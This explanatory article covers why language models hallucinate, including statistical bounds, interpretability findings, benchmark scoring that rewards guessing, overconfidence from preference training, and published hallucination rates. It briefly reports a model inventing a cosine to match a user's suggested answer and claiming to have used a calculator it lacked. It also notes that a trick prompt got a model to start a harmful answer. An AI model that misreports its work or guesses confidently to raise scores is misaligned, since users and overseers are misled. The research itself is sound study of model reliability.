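For birthdays, |E| is 364. A calibrated model trained on 100 million statements has an error rate of at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. The minimum is 19.3% for ten billion statements and 7.7% for one million, because small samples make the estimate less certain. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to this minimum. It memorises every answer in the training text, abstains as often as the source does, and otherwise guesses at random. With 100 million statements, there is at least a 99% chance that its error rate is at most 20.1%.

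The one-fifth error rate counts each question as often as the source contains it, so Einstein's birthday counts many times. A tester who asked about each person once would find a higher rate. The bound is also not useful for facts that are always repeated, such as country capitals, which have a singleton rate of about zero and which models rarely get wrong. Models are much more likely to make errors on dates from obituaries and details from the minutes of town meetings.

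In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested an earlier form of the bound. They trained bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As they raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This share could stay below the singleton rate because miscalibration also rose.

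The researchers then deliberately worsened calibration in small language models trained on invented biographies. With a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times at the end of training. In T5-Small, this cut false statements by roughly 40% and barely changed accuracy on direct questions. The extra repetition moved probability towards facts the model had learned well. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. The direction of the main effect supports the theory, but these models are tiny by current standards. The paper's two listed reviewers were also Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original bound.

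### Patterns that a model represents badly

Missing facts can't explain why chatbots have miscounted letters, because the rule is simple and the word is in the question. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 7.

A likely cause is that the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, and a token's number doesn't show which letters it contains. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same developer, writes the letters out one at a time and then counts them correctly. The two models probably had similar training data, so the difference seems to come from how they do the task.

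The theory also covers errors that occur because a type of model cannot fit the data well. If opt is the lowest share of wrong labels that a type of model can reach with any parameters and any threshold, the error rate is at least 2 × opt, less the same corrections as before. For example, the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", but a trigram model uses only "out of" and so gives both the same continuations. If the two sentences are equally common and these are the only choices, the model gets at least half of them wrong. Correcting this error requires a better model, because more training text can supply a missing fact, such as a birthday, but cannot make a trigram model use earlier words.

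The singleton account doesn't explain invented references. Few references should appear only once in the training data, because authors list their articles on web pages and in CVs, and other authors cite them. The lower bound on errors is therefore low, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, but they don't test the idea.

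OpenAI's preprint lists further causes. Some problems, such as breaking a strong cipher, are too hard for any computer. Some questions differ from anything in the training text, so a model may wrongly answer whether a pound of feathers weighs less than a pound of lead. Training text also contains myths, which a model may repeat. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort causes by whether they arise in the data, in training or during text generation, and stress that these causes can compound one another.

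### Must every model hallucinate?

The bound began in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and it depends on the model being calibrated. OpenAI's preprint describes a system that never hallucinates. It combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, so it can give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. Its calibration error, δ, is large, so Theorem 1 doesn't require it to make errors. The preprint concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

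Post-training can make a model less calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, who developed the theory with researchers at OpenAI, said in a talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. In practice, scoring that rewards guessing encourages hallucination.

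The quantity δ compares the probabilities of generated texts with those in the training source. It doesn't measure whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, so a model can have a large δ without being overconfident. The abstaining model in the table, for example, has a δ of 80%.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a model as a computable function, meaning one that a program can calculate, and compares it with a "ground truth" function f that gives the only correct output for every input. The paper proves that for any model, whatever its design or training, there is some computable f for which it hallucinates.

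The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and lists all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines f, the function that gives the correct answers, so that f(s₀) differs from h₀'s output on s₀, f(s₁) differs from h₁'s output on s₁, and so on. If h₂ answers "Canberra" to s₂, then f(s₂) is something else. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. To make each model wrong infinitely often, the proof defines f(s₂) to differ from the outputs of h₀, h₁ and h₂ on s₂, and follows the same rule for every input. Then h₂ is wrong on s₂ and every later input.

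Xu and colleagues prove that no model can match every computable truth function. They construct one such function, f, to contradict the models, so the proof doesn't show that capitals, birthdays or other subjects people ask about behave like f. They argue that the result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it. That is reasonable for a system meant to solve every computable problem, but most users want a system with a narrower purpose.

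Their definition is also stricter than the ordinary one. Because f(s) is the only correct output, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever f(s) is something else. The calculator and database would therefore hallucinate constantly by their definition but never by Kalai and colleagues' definition, and this difference explains much of the apparent disagreement.

"Infinitely many" errors may also be very rare. There are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, and a model could get all of them wrong without any user noticing. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the theorem of Xu and colleagues by constructing one set of acceptable answers on which every model fails infinitely often, yet argues that the probability of hallucination can still be made negligible. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats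 the diagonal argument and calls hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional", but the proof doesn't support that description because it doesn't show how often errors occur. The paper also acknowledges that the argument needs a truth function defined outside the list of models.

OpenAI's preprint cites two theoretical studies that may point to a more practical limit. They show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. The calculator and database avoid errors by producing only a very narrow range of text.

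### Familiar names and the default refusal

The theory treats a model as a set of probabilities and doesn't describe the computation that produces them. In 2025 Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published a study of that computation in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers split the network's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable concept, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. They then graphed how features strengthen or suppress one another on a given prompt.

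One test used a name that sounds made up, Michael Batkin. When the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it produced "pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, its reply was an apology that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. The graph of the features behind the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group, and features for unfamiliar names activate it more strongly. Declining therefore appears to be the model's default in a conversation.

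A question about Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group, so the model answers "basketball". To test this, the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, and the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they weakened those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified".

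The same mechanism can fail without any intervention by researchers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model declined without intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

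Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attributes such misfires to cases where the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy example looks a little different. The model had plainly learned that Karpathy works on deep learning, since it named a plausible paper in that field, but it lacked a link between him and a particular title. This may help explain invented references, where the author and subject are often familiar and only the combination is false.

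Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and many interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal levels. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Later work suggests that these features don't depend on whether the facts a model has stored are true. Ferrando and colleagues had found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using English prompts. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* extends their work to other languages. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and changing the features still affected its answer.

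A model can also say "I don't know" because of the role it is playing, even when it knows the answer. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers told Claude Haiku 3.5 that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without that instruction, it gave the correct answer, 3√3. The preschooler role had strengthened the model's "I don't know" features, as had a feature for difficult problems. In the same role, the model still answered when asked for the square root of 25.

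### Facts that lose to stronger associations

A model can make errors about facts that it states correctly when asked directly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which leading modern physicist did not come up with special relativity, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The answer is Fermi, but a model may say "Einstein" because training text connects that name with special relativity so often that the association outweighs the word "not".

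The researchers built 2,925 questions of this kind from pairs of similar scientists. Each description fitted both people except for one decisive fact. They tested four model families without web search, each at two levels of reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When the prompt also contained profiles of both scientists, no error rate exceeded 3.4%, and six of the eight settings produced no errors.

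Two extra questions for each pair checked whether the model could supply the relevant facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its lower reasoning setting, answered both correctly for 76% of the pairs, yet chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These wrong choices made up 61% of all its errors. In every setting, the model failed both extra questions in no more than 5.5% of its errors. The singleton bound doesn't describe errors made when the model could supply both facts, because training had already stored the information. More reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but Gemini did slightly worse with it. Comparisons between Gemini and the others need some caution because Gemini helped to write the questions.

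Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a mathematical model in which two associations compete, and the one more common in pretraining determines the output. For the main theorem, they assume that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two. The theorem depends heavily on this assumption, although an appendix allows the prompt a limited influence. They also couldn't measure how often the associations occur in the training text of commercial models.

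The models did not simply favour famous people. The incorrect scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but every model had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that specific associations compete, such as the one between a person and a prize. This fits the results, but the experiments show only that models have the facts and fail to use them, not what happens inside the network. Detectors that read internal signals also do poorly on these errors.

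The researchers also wrote 500 everyday questions with a tempting wrong answer. One is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Walking is tempting because the distance is short, but the car has to be there to be washed. Gemini answered 3.6% of the questions wrongly, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Many people would call these reasoning mistakes rather than hallucinations, but here too the models follow a common association instead of a stated fact.

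### Errors that later text builds on

Once the software adds a token to the text, every later prediction depends on it, so one false name can lead to a paragraph of consistent false detail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly expanded PGGB as the name of an investment fund, then said the fund was listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Nobody has traced that answer inside the model, but a stock exchange is a natural thing to mention after a fund.

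OpenAI's preprint lists these "snowballing effects" among the causes that other researchers have proposed. It also warns against blaming hallucination on word-by-word generation alone, since people also speak one word at a time. Theorem 1 would apply equally to a model that produced whole documents at once. The theory explains why the first error occurs, which can then grow through snowballing.

Anthropic's circuit study offers some evidence that models tend to finish a sentence they have started, although it comes from a harmful request and not a factual question. A trick prompt led Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin answering a request that it should have refused. After the opening phrase, there was still about a 5% chance that it would break off and refuse. Further into the sentence, nearly every likely continuation carried on with the answer, and the model refused only in the next sentence. Anthropic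 attributes this partly to features that promote grammar and consistency. The same features might lead a model to finish a false statement, but the study didn't test that.

A mistake in the user's question can have a similar effect. The researchers gave the model a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and added that someone had worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to get this. When they suggested other answers, it produced other cosines to match. When they suggested no answer, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a calculation inside the network, though their method could have missed one.

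## Why models guess and sound sure instead of admitting doubt

After pretraining, two pressures make a model less likely to answer "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give no credit for abstaining, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that has learned the same facts but answers "I don't know" when unsure. Preference training can also favour answers that sound sure, because people who compare two answers often can't tell which is right.

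### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On questions where a model has a 10% chance of being right, it averages 0.1 points by answering and zero by abstaining. In OpenAI's example of an unknown birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and over thousands of questions these lucky hits give the guessing model a higher score than one that abstains.

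Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response to a question graded 0 or 1, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. They assume that abstentions always get 0 and that each question has at least one response that gets 1. If the number of plausible responses is finite, at least one of them must have some chance of being right, so its expected score is higher than the 0 for abstaining.

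They also reviewed ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards and found that nearly all of them grade this way. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams with no "I don't know" option. SWE-bench, which sets real software problems, gives a faulty repair and an admission of uncertainty the same score. Only WildBench offers some credit for uncertainty. It uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests out of ten. The model is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with faults such as hallucinations. "I don't know" may therefore score less than a helpful answer with invented details.

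Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks influence models indirectly, because developers choose data, designs and algorithms partly to raise benchmark scores. This is plausible, but they don't measure how strong the influence is. The link is more direct when developers train models on tasks that a program can check. If the program gives 1 for a right result and 0 for everything else, the same arithmetic applies to the training reward, and every lucky guess makes the model more likely to guess again.

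OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older model, o4-mini, had slightly higher accuracy across all questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. When the models answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time and o4-mini 24%.

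Kalai and colleagues later ran a similar comparison in which GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right, against 20.6% for o4-mini. When they added an instruction never to abstain and to guess when unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more often. The instruction also raised GPT-5-mini's errors from 20.8% to 76.7%. It gained about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions, which suggests that most of its abstentions had been sensible.

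### Penalties for wrong answers

Taking away points for errors changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores zero, a model with probability p of being right expects p − L(1 − p) points from answering. This is above zero only when

> p > L/(1 + L)

For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the choice depends on the penalty:

| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score from answering at 60% | Better choice |
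|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |

A benchmark can create the same incentive without deducting points by giving L/(1 + L) points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. With L = 3, abstaining earns 0.75 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average, so the model should still abstain.

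In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, o4-mini ranks ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini when wrong answers carry no penalty, but a penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. With a one-point penalty (L = 1), gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini −51.

Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers, but no single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question, unlike "closed rubrics", which leave it out. One open rubric tells the model that abstaining earns 75% of the credit, so it should abstain if its chance of being right is below 75%. With open rubrics, a tester can check whether the same model guesses when errors carry no penalty and abstains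 when the penalty is high.

### The consistency-check experiment

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would give developers more reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They chose a consistency check in which the model answers a question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. The software returns the first answer if they do and "I don't know" if they don't.

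They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The instructions for their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5 but give the same total cost, so it is unclear which OpenAI model they used. Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
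|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no stated rule and no penalty for wrong answers (L = 0), the score is plain accuracy, which the check lowered by 3 to 13 points. But the check also cut GPT-5's error rate from 44% to 14% and Claude's from 30% to 20%. These error rates are calculated by subtracting the score at L = 1 from the score at L = 0, since the score at L = 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still conclude that the check made the models worse.

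Once the question stated the rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At L = 0, the instruction forbids abstaining, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The gains there show that developers can adapt the method to a stated rule, but not that abstaining improves accuracy. The penalty also accounts for much of the benefit, since the check raised all four scores at L = 1 even when the question didn't mention the rule.

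Higher penalties exposed the models' overconfidence. They usually abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reprints their scores without the check. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero, but the models' scores ranged from −0.05 (Gemini) to −0.31 (GPT-5) with L = 3, and from −1.01 (Claude) to −1.50 (Gemini) with L = 9.

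Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, because real users seldom state a penalty. A good score under open rubrics shows that a model can apply a threshold it is given, but not that it would choose a sensible one when a nurse asks about a dose without saying how serious a mistake would be. The researchers suggest that closed tests with penalties suited to each situation could measure this, although someone would have to decide how bad each error is. Their three grades (right, wrong and abstained) also give no separate credit for a hedged answer such as "I would guess that it was 1847".

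### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Moon tested the idea on 12 versions of small open models, taken from three post-training stages in four families (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). With the threshold set at 75%, all 12 scored below zero on 1,000 short factual questions.

Moon then added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". On a 500-question subset, this raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. The threshold itself had almost no effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% should never make a model abstain less, but abstention fell by 0.8 points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it. The final version of OLMo 3 was also inconsistent on 40% of the questions, abstaining at one threshold but answering at a stricter one, or switching back and forth in a similar way.

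The models might have estimated poorly how likely their answers were to be correct, so Moon also gave them that probability. Moon showed each model its own answer, the probability that it was correct, and the scoring rule, then asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average result was 0.04.

Eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters responded little more to the threshold. With the "I abstain" line, raising it changed their abstention rate by between −0.6 and +4.8 points. The frontier models in the *Nature* experiment did better, so Moon's results may not apply to them. But the mere mention of abstaining can raise abstention under an open rubric. Moon therefore recommends reporting how often a model abstains, which questions it answers, and how its decisions change with the threshold.

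The wording of a scoring rule can matter even when the arithmetic doesn't change. Moon cites a finding from *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) that the reward for abstaining affected models' decisions far more than the penalty for errors did. Kalai and colleagues saw similar performance with both wordings, but only in a small test.

These results don't refute the case for open rubrics as a target for developers, since nobody had trained these models to follow them. But training may not be simple. Moon trained the final OLMo 3 model with thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which was not in the training data, the model answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50% threshold.

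### Changes to benchmarks

OpenAI's 2025 preprint called for new scoring on the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence beside them. Some evaluators have since begun penalising wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, cites the preprint's argument as a reason to score a wrong guess below an abstention. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the test's net score runs from −100 to 100 and doesn't penalise refusals. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka explains that version 5.0 of the company's Intelligence Index, a combined ranking of models, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also used a net score, adding one point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer.

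Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, has instead encouraged models to guess. Its *SimpleQA Verified* test uses a revised set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions and reports plain accuracy. When the prompt contained only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so the scores partly measured willingness to guess. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that wrong answers carry no penalty and asking for a single best guess. The average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%. This is in effect an open rubric with L = 0. It makes comparisons of knowledge fairer, but it cannot show whether a model would abstain when it should.

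### How preference training rewards assured wording

In preference training, people's choices between answers replace an answer key. Suppose a person must choose between "The bridge opened in 1847" and "I think the bridge opened in 1847, but I'm not certain". A person who knows the date can reward the model for being right, but one who doesn't cannot penalise an error, which is the same as setting L to zero. That person may well choose the first sentence because it looks more expert. A reward model trained on many such choices will then score confident wording higher, including on questions no person has rated.

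Optimisation can turn people's mild preference for assured answers into a strong tendency for the model to give them. Suppose people choose the assured version of an answer over the hedged one 60% of the time. In the usual formulation of RLHF, the assured version then scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Training also applies a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The policy that best balances score against this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the assured version over the hedged one by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that originally used the two versions equally often would then hedge less than 2% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but it pushes in the same direction.

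*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* similarly argues that models learn to maximise apparent confidence and fluency because these are associated with higher reward. *I-CALM* cites two earlier studies as evidence that RLHF can amplify overconfident language. Preferences also affect other features of an answer, such as its length.

### Calibration before and after preference training

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 lost calibration during reinforcement learning, an early example of the effect. Moon looked for a similar change in the four open families by comparing each model before and after preference training on 500 multiple-choice questions. Overconfidence, based on the probability of the chosen option, rose in all four families, by 9.3 points on average, while accuracy barely changed. The largest increase was in OLMo 2, from 10.3 to 23.8 points. The preference-trained versions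 came from direct preference optimisation or a related method, so the effect doesn't depend on a separate reward model.

Most of the increase in calibration error appears to come from exaggerated probabilities rather than lost information. A standard correction called temperature scaling flattens all of a model's probabilities by the same rule. For example, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to total 100%, which turns 90% and 10% into 75% and 25%. After Moon fitted a temperature for each model, calibration error was about the same before and after preference training, and the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Moon cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which a single temperature also corrected much of the apparent miscalibration of RLHF models.

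More overconfidence on multiple-choice questions did not lead to worse decisions about when to abstain. In all four families, scores on the short factual questions with a stated 75% threshold improved after preference training. OLMo 3's score rose from −0.79 to −0.28, still worse than always abstaining. Other studies that Moon cites found that later training can make a model's confidence either more or less useful. The effect of preference training on calibration is therefore mixed.

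### Internal confidence and stated confidence

A model's words can be more confident than its internal probabilities. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked five models released from 2022 to 2024 to answer reasoning questions and estimate their chance of being right. The models overestimated that chance by between 20% (o1) and 60% (GPT-3.5). Their stated confidence was very similar, even though their accuracy differed widely. Human participants got 66% of the answers right and put their chances at 70% on average. They put their chances at 50% for nearly 35% of their answers, and their confidence varied far more than the models'.

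Moon found the same narrow range of stated confidence in newer open models. The final version of OLMo 3 stated at least 90% confidence for 93% of its answers, and Tulu 3 did so for 99%. When Moon told the 12 models to answer every question, they got only 35% to 61% right.

Yet the models had some information about which answers were wrong. In a new chat, Moon showed each model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of the reply "True". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this probability separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.81 for OLMo 3 and 0.75 for Tulu 3. A user who sees only a stated figure such as "95" gets almost none of this information, but the model also gives some probability to other numbers. When Moon averaged all the numbers from 0 to 100, weighted by their probabilities, the result for OLMo 3 scored 0.79.

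Preference training cannot be the only cause of such high figures. In OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, at least 98% of the confidence figures the models stated were 90% or higher after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. One possible reason is that the example responses used in fine-tuning rarely express doubt, but Moon didn't test this. The results also cover only confidence stated as a percentage, so they don't show how often the models would write "I think" in an ordinary answer.

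### The problem with constant hedging

Hedging helps only if a model does it more often on answers that are likely to be wrong, so hedging every answer is no more useful than hedging none. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with a 90% chance of being right on 40 of them and a 40% chance on the other 60. It should get 36 + 24 = 60 right. If it adds "I may be wrong" to all 100, readers can't tell which answers to check. If it hedges only the 60 weaker ones, they learn that 90% of the unhedged answers are right, compared with 40% of the hedged ones. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but selective hedging is more helpful as long as readers take notice of it.

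Error penalties also discourage too much caution. With L = 1, this model would score on average 60 − 40 = 20 points if it answered every question, 36 − 4 = 32 if it answered only the 40 stronger questions, and zero if it always abstained.

Moon's models lost points in this way. With the "I abstain" line and a 50% threshold, they answered only 7% of the questions and scored about 0.05 points per question on the L = 1 scale. Moon compared this with a separate program that used the probability of "True", corrected for overconfidence, to decide when to return a model's best guess. The program answered 46% of the questions, got 71% of those right and scored about 0.18. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because Moon fitted the correction on graded answers from the same set of questions.

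## How often current models hallucinate

Published hallucination rates for the same model can differ by tens of percentage points because testers differ in the task they set (such as recalling a date or summarising a report), the total they divide the errors by, how they count "I don't know", and who or what grades the answers. Readers need to know all four to interpret a rate.

### Recall without search

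SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test what a model can recall without documents or web search, using short questions with a single right answer. The 6,000 questions in AA-Omniscience cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Only an expert should know the answers, so error rates are much higher than they would be on everyday questions. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Few users write such an instruction, so models may well guess more often in ordinary use.

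A second language model grades each answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of questions in these four groups, then

> hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
>
> net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

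The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer fully correctly, whether its answer was wrong, partial or missing.

In April 2026 Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, listed GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20. Its hallucination rate, which arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quotes, was 86%. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43 correctly, and 86% of 43 is 37, which matches the net score (57 − 37 = 20). GPT-5.5 therefore answered 37% of all questions wrongly, and about 39% of its answers were wrong if we ignore the few partial ones.

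The same blog post describes GPT-5.5 as hallucinating three times more than GLM-5.2, an open model with a rate of 28%. GPT-5.5 would give three times as many wrong answers only if both models got the same number of questions right. If GLM-5.2 got 30 out of every 100 questions right, for example, it would answer 28% of the other 70 wrongly. That is about 20 wrong answers, roughly half as many as GPT-5.5 gave per 100 questions.

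Changing the denominator can even reverse a ranking. The figures below come from the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, without the consistency check or a stated scoring rule.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all questions | 71% | 37% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 28% | 30% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 28% | 45% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 97% | 48% |

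The third row is the most relevant to someone who has just received an answer from one of these models, and Gemini does much better on it. The last row uses the AA-Omniscience definition, except for partial answers. Gemini does much worse on that row because it almost never abstained.

### The latest recall scores

The best models now give far fewer wrong answers on AA-Omniscience than the best models of a year ago did. Some entries in this table, including all the shares of wrong answers, were calculated using the formulas above.

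| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong, out of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | at most 65% | at most 21% | at most 60% | 44 |
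| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026, version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 67 |

The limits for GPT-6 Astra follow from its net score and from the fact that it was not among the three most accurate entries Artificial Analysis listed in September. The lowest of those three scored 65%.

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Fable 5.2 answered 12% of questions wrongly on the new version of the benchmark, launched in October 2026. This result is more impressive than it looks because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

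Small changes between dates are less trustworthy because the grading can also change. Fable 5's hallucination rate was 48% on the June board and 63.6% by September, but Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade answers on its tests in August. The new graders may explain some or all of the rise of about 16 points, so it does not necessarily mean that the model became less reliable.

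Developers also publish their own tests, but these are hard to compare with AA-Omniscience. OpenAI reran conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the mistake the user had reported. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

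For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, *Honesty & Hallucinations* reproduces Anthropic's results on a multilingual test of facts. The model was wrong on 12.1% of the questions, unsure on 55.2%, and right on about a third. If its hallucination rate were calculated as in AA-Omniscience, by dividing wrong answers by all questions it didn't get right, it would be 12.1/(12.1 + 55.2), or 18%. In another test, the model rejected a false assumption in the user's question 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6.

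### Faithfulness to a supplied document

A model that recalls facts poorly may do well when it is given them, so some tests supply a document. In Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, the model receives a long document and a request, and several language models judge whether the document supports everything in the response. They first disqualify responses that don't properly address the request, because a model could otherwise score well by writing a few safe but useless sentences.

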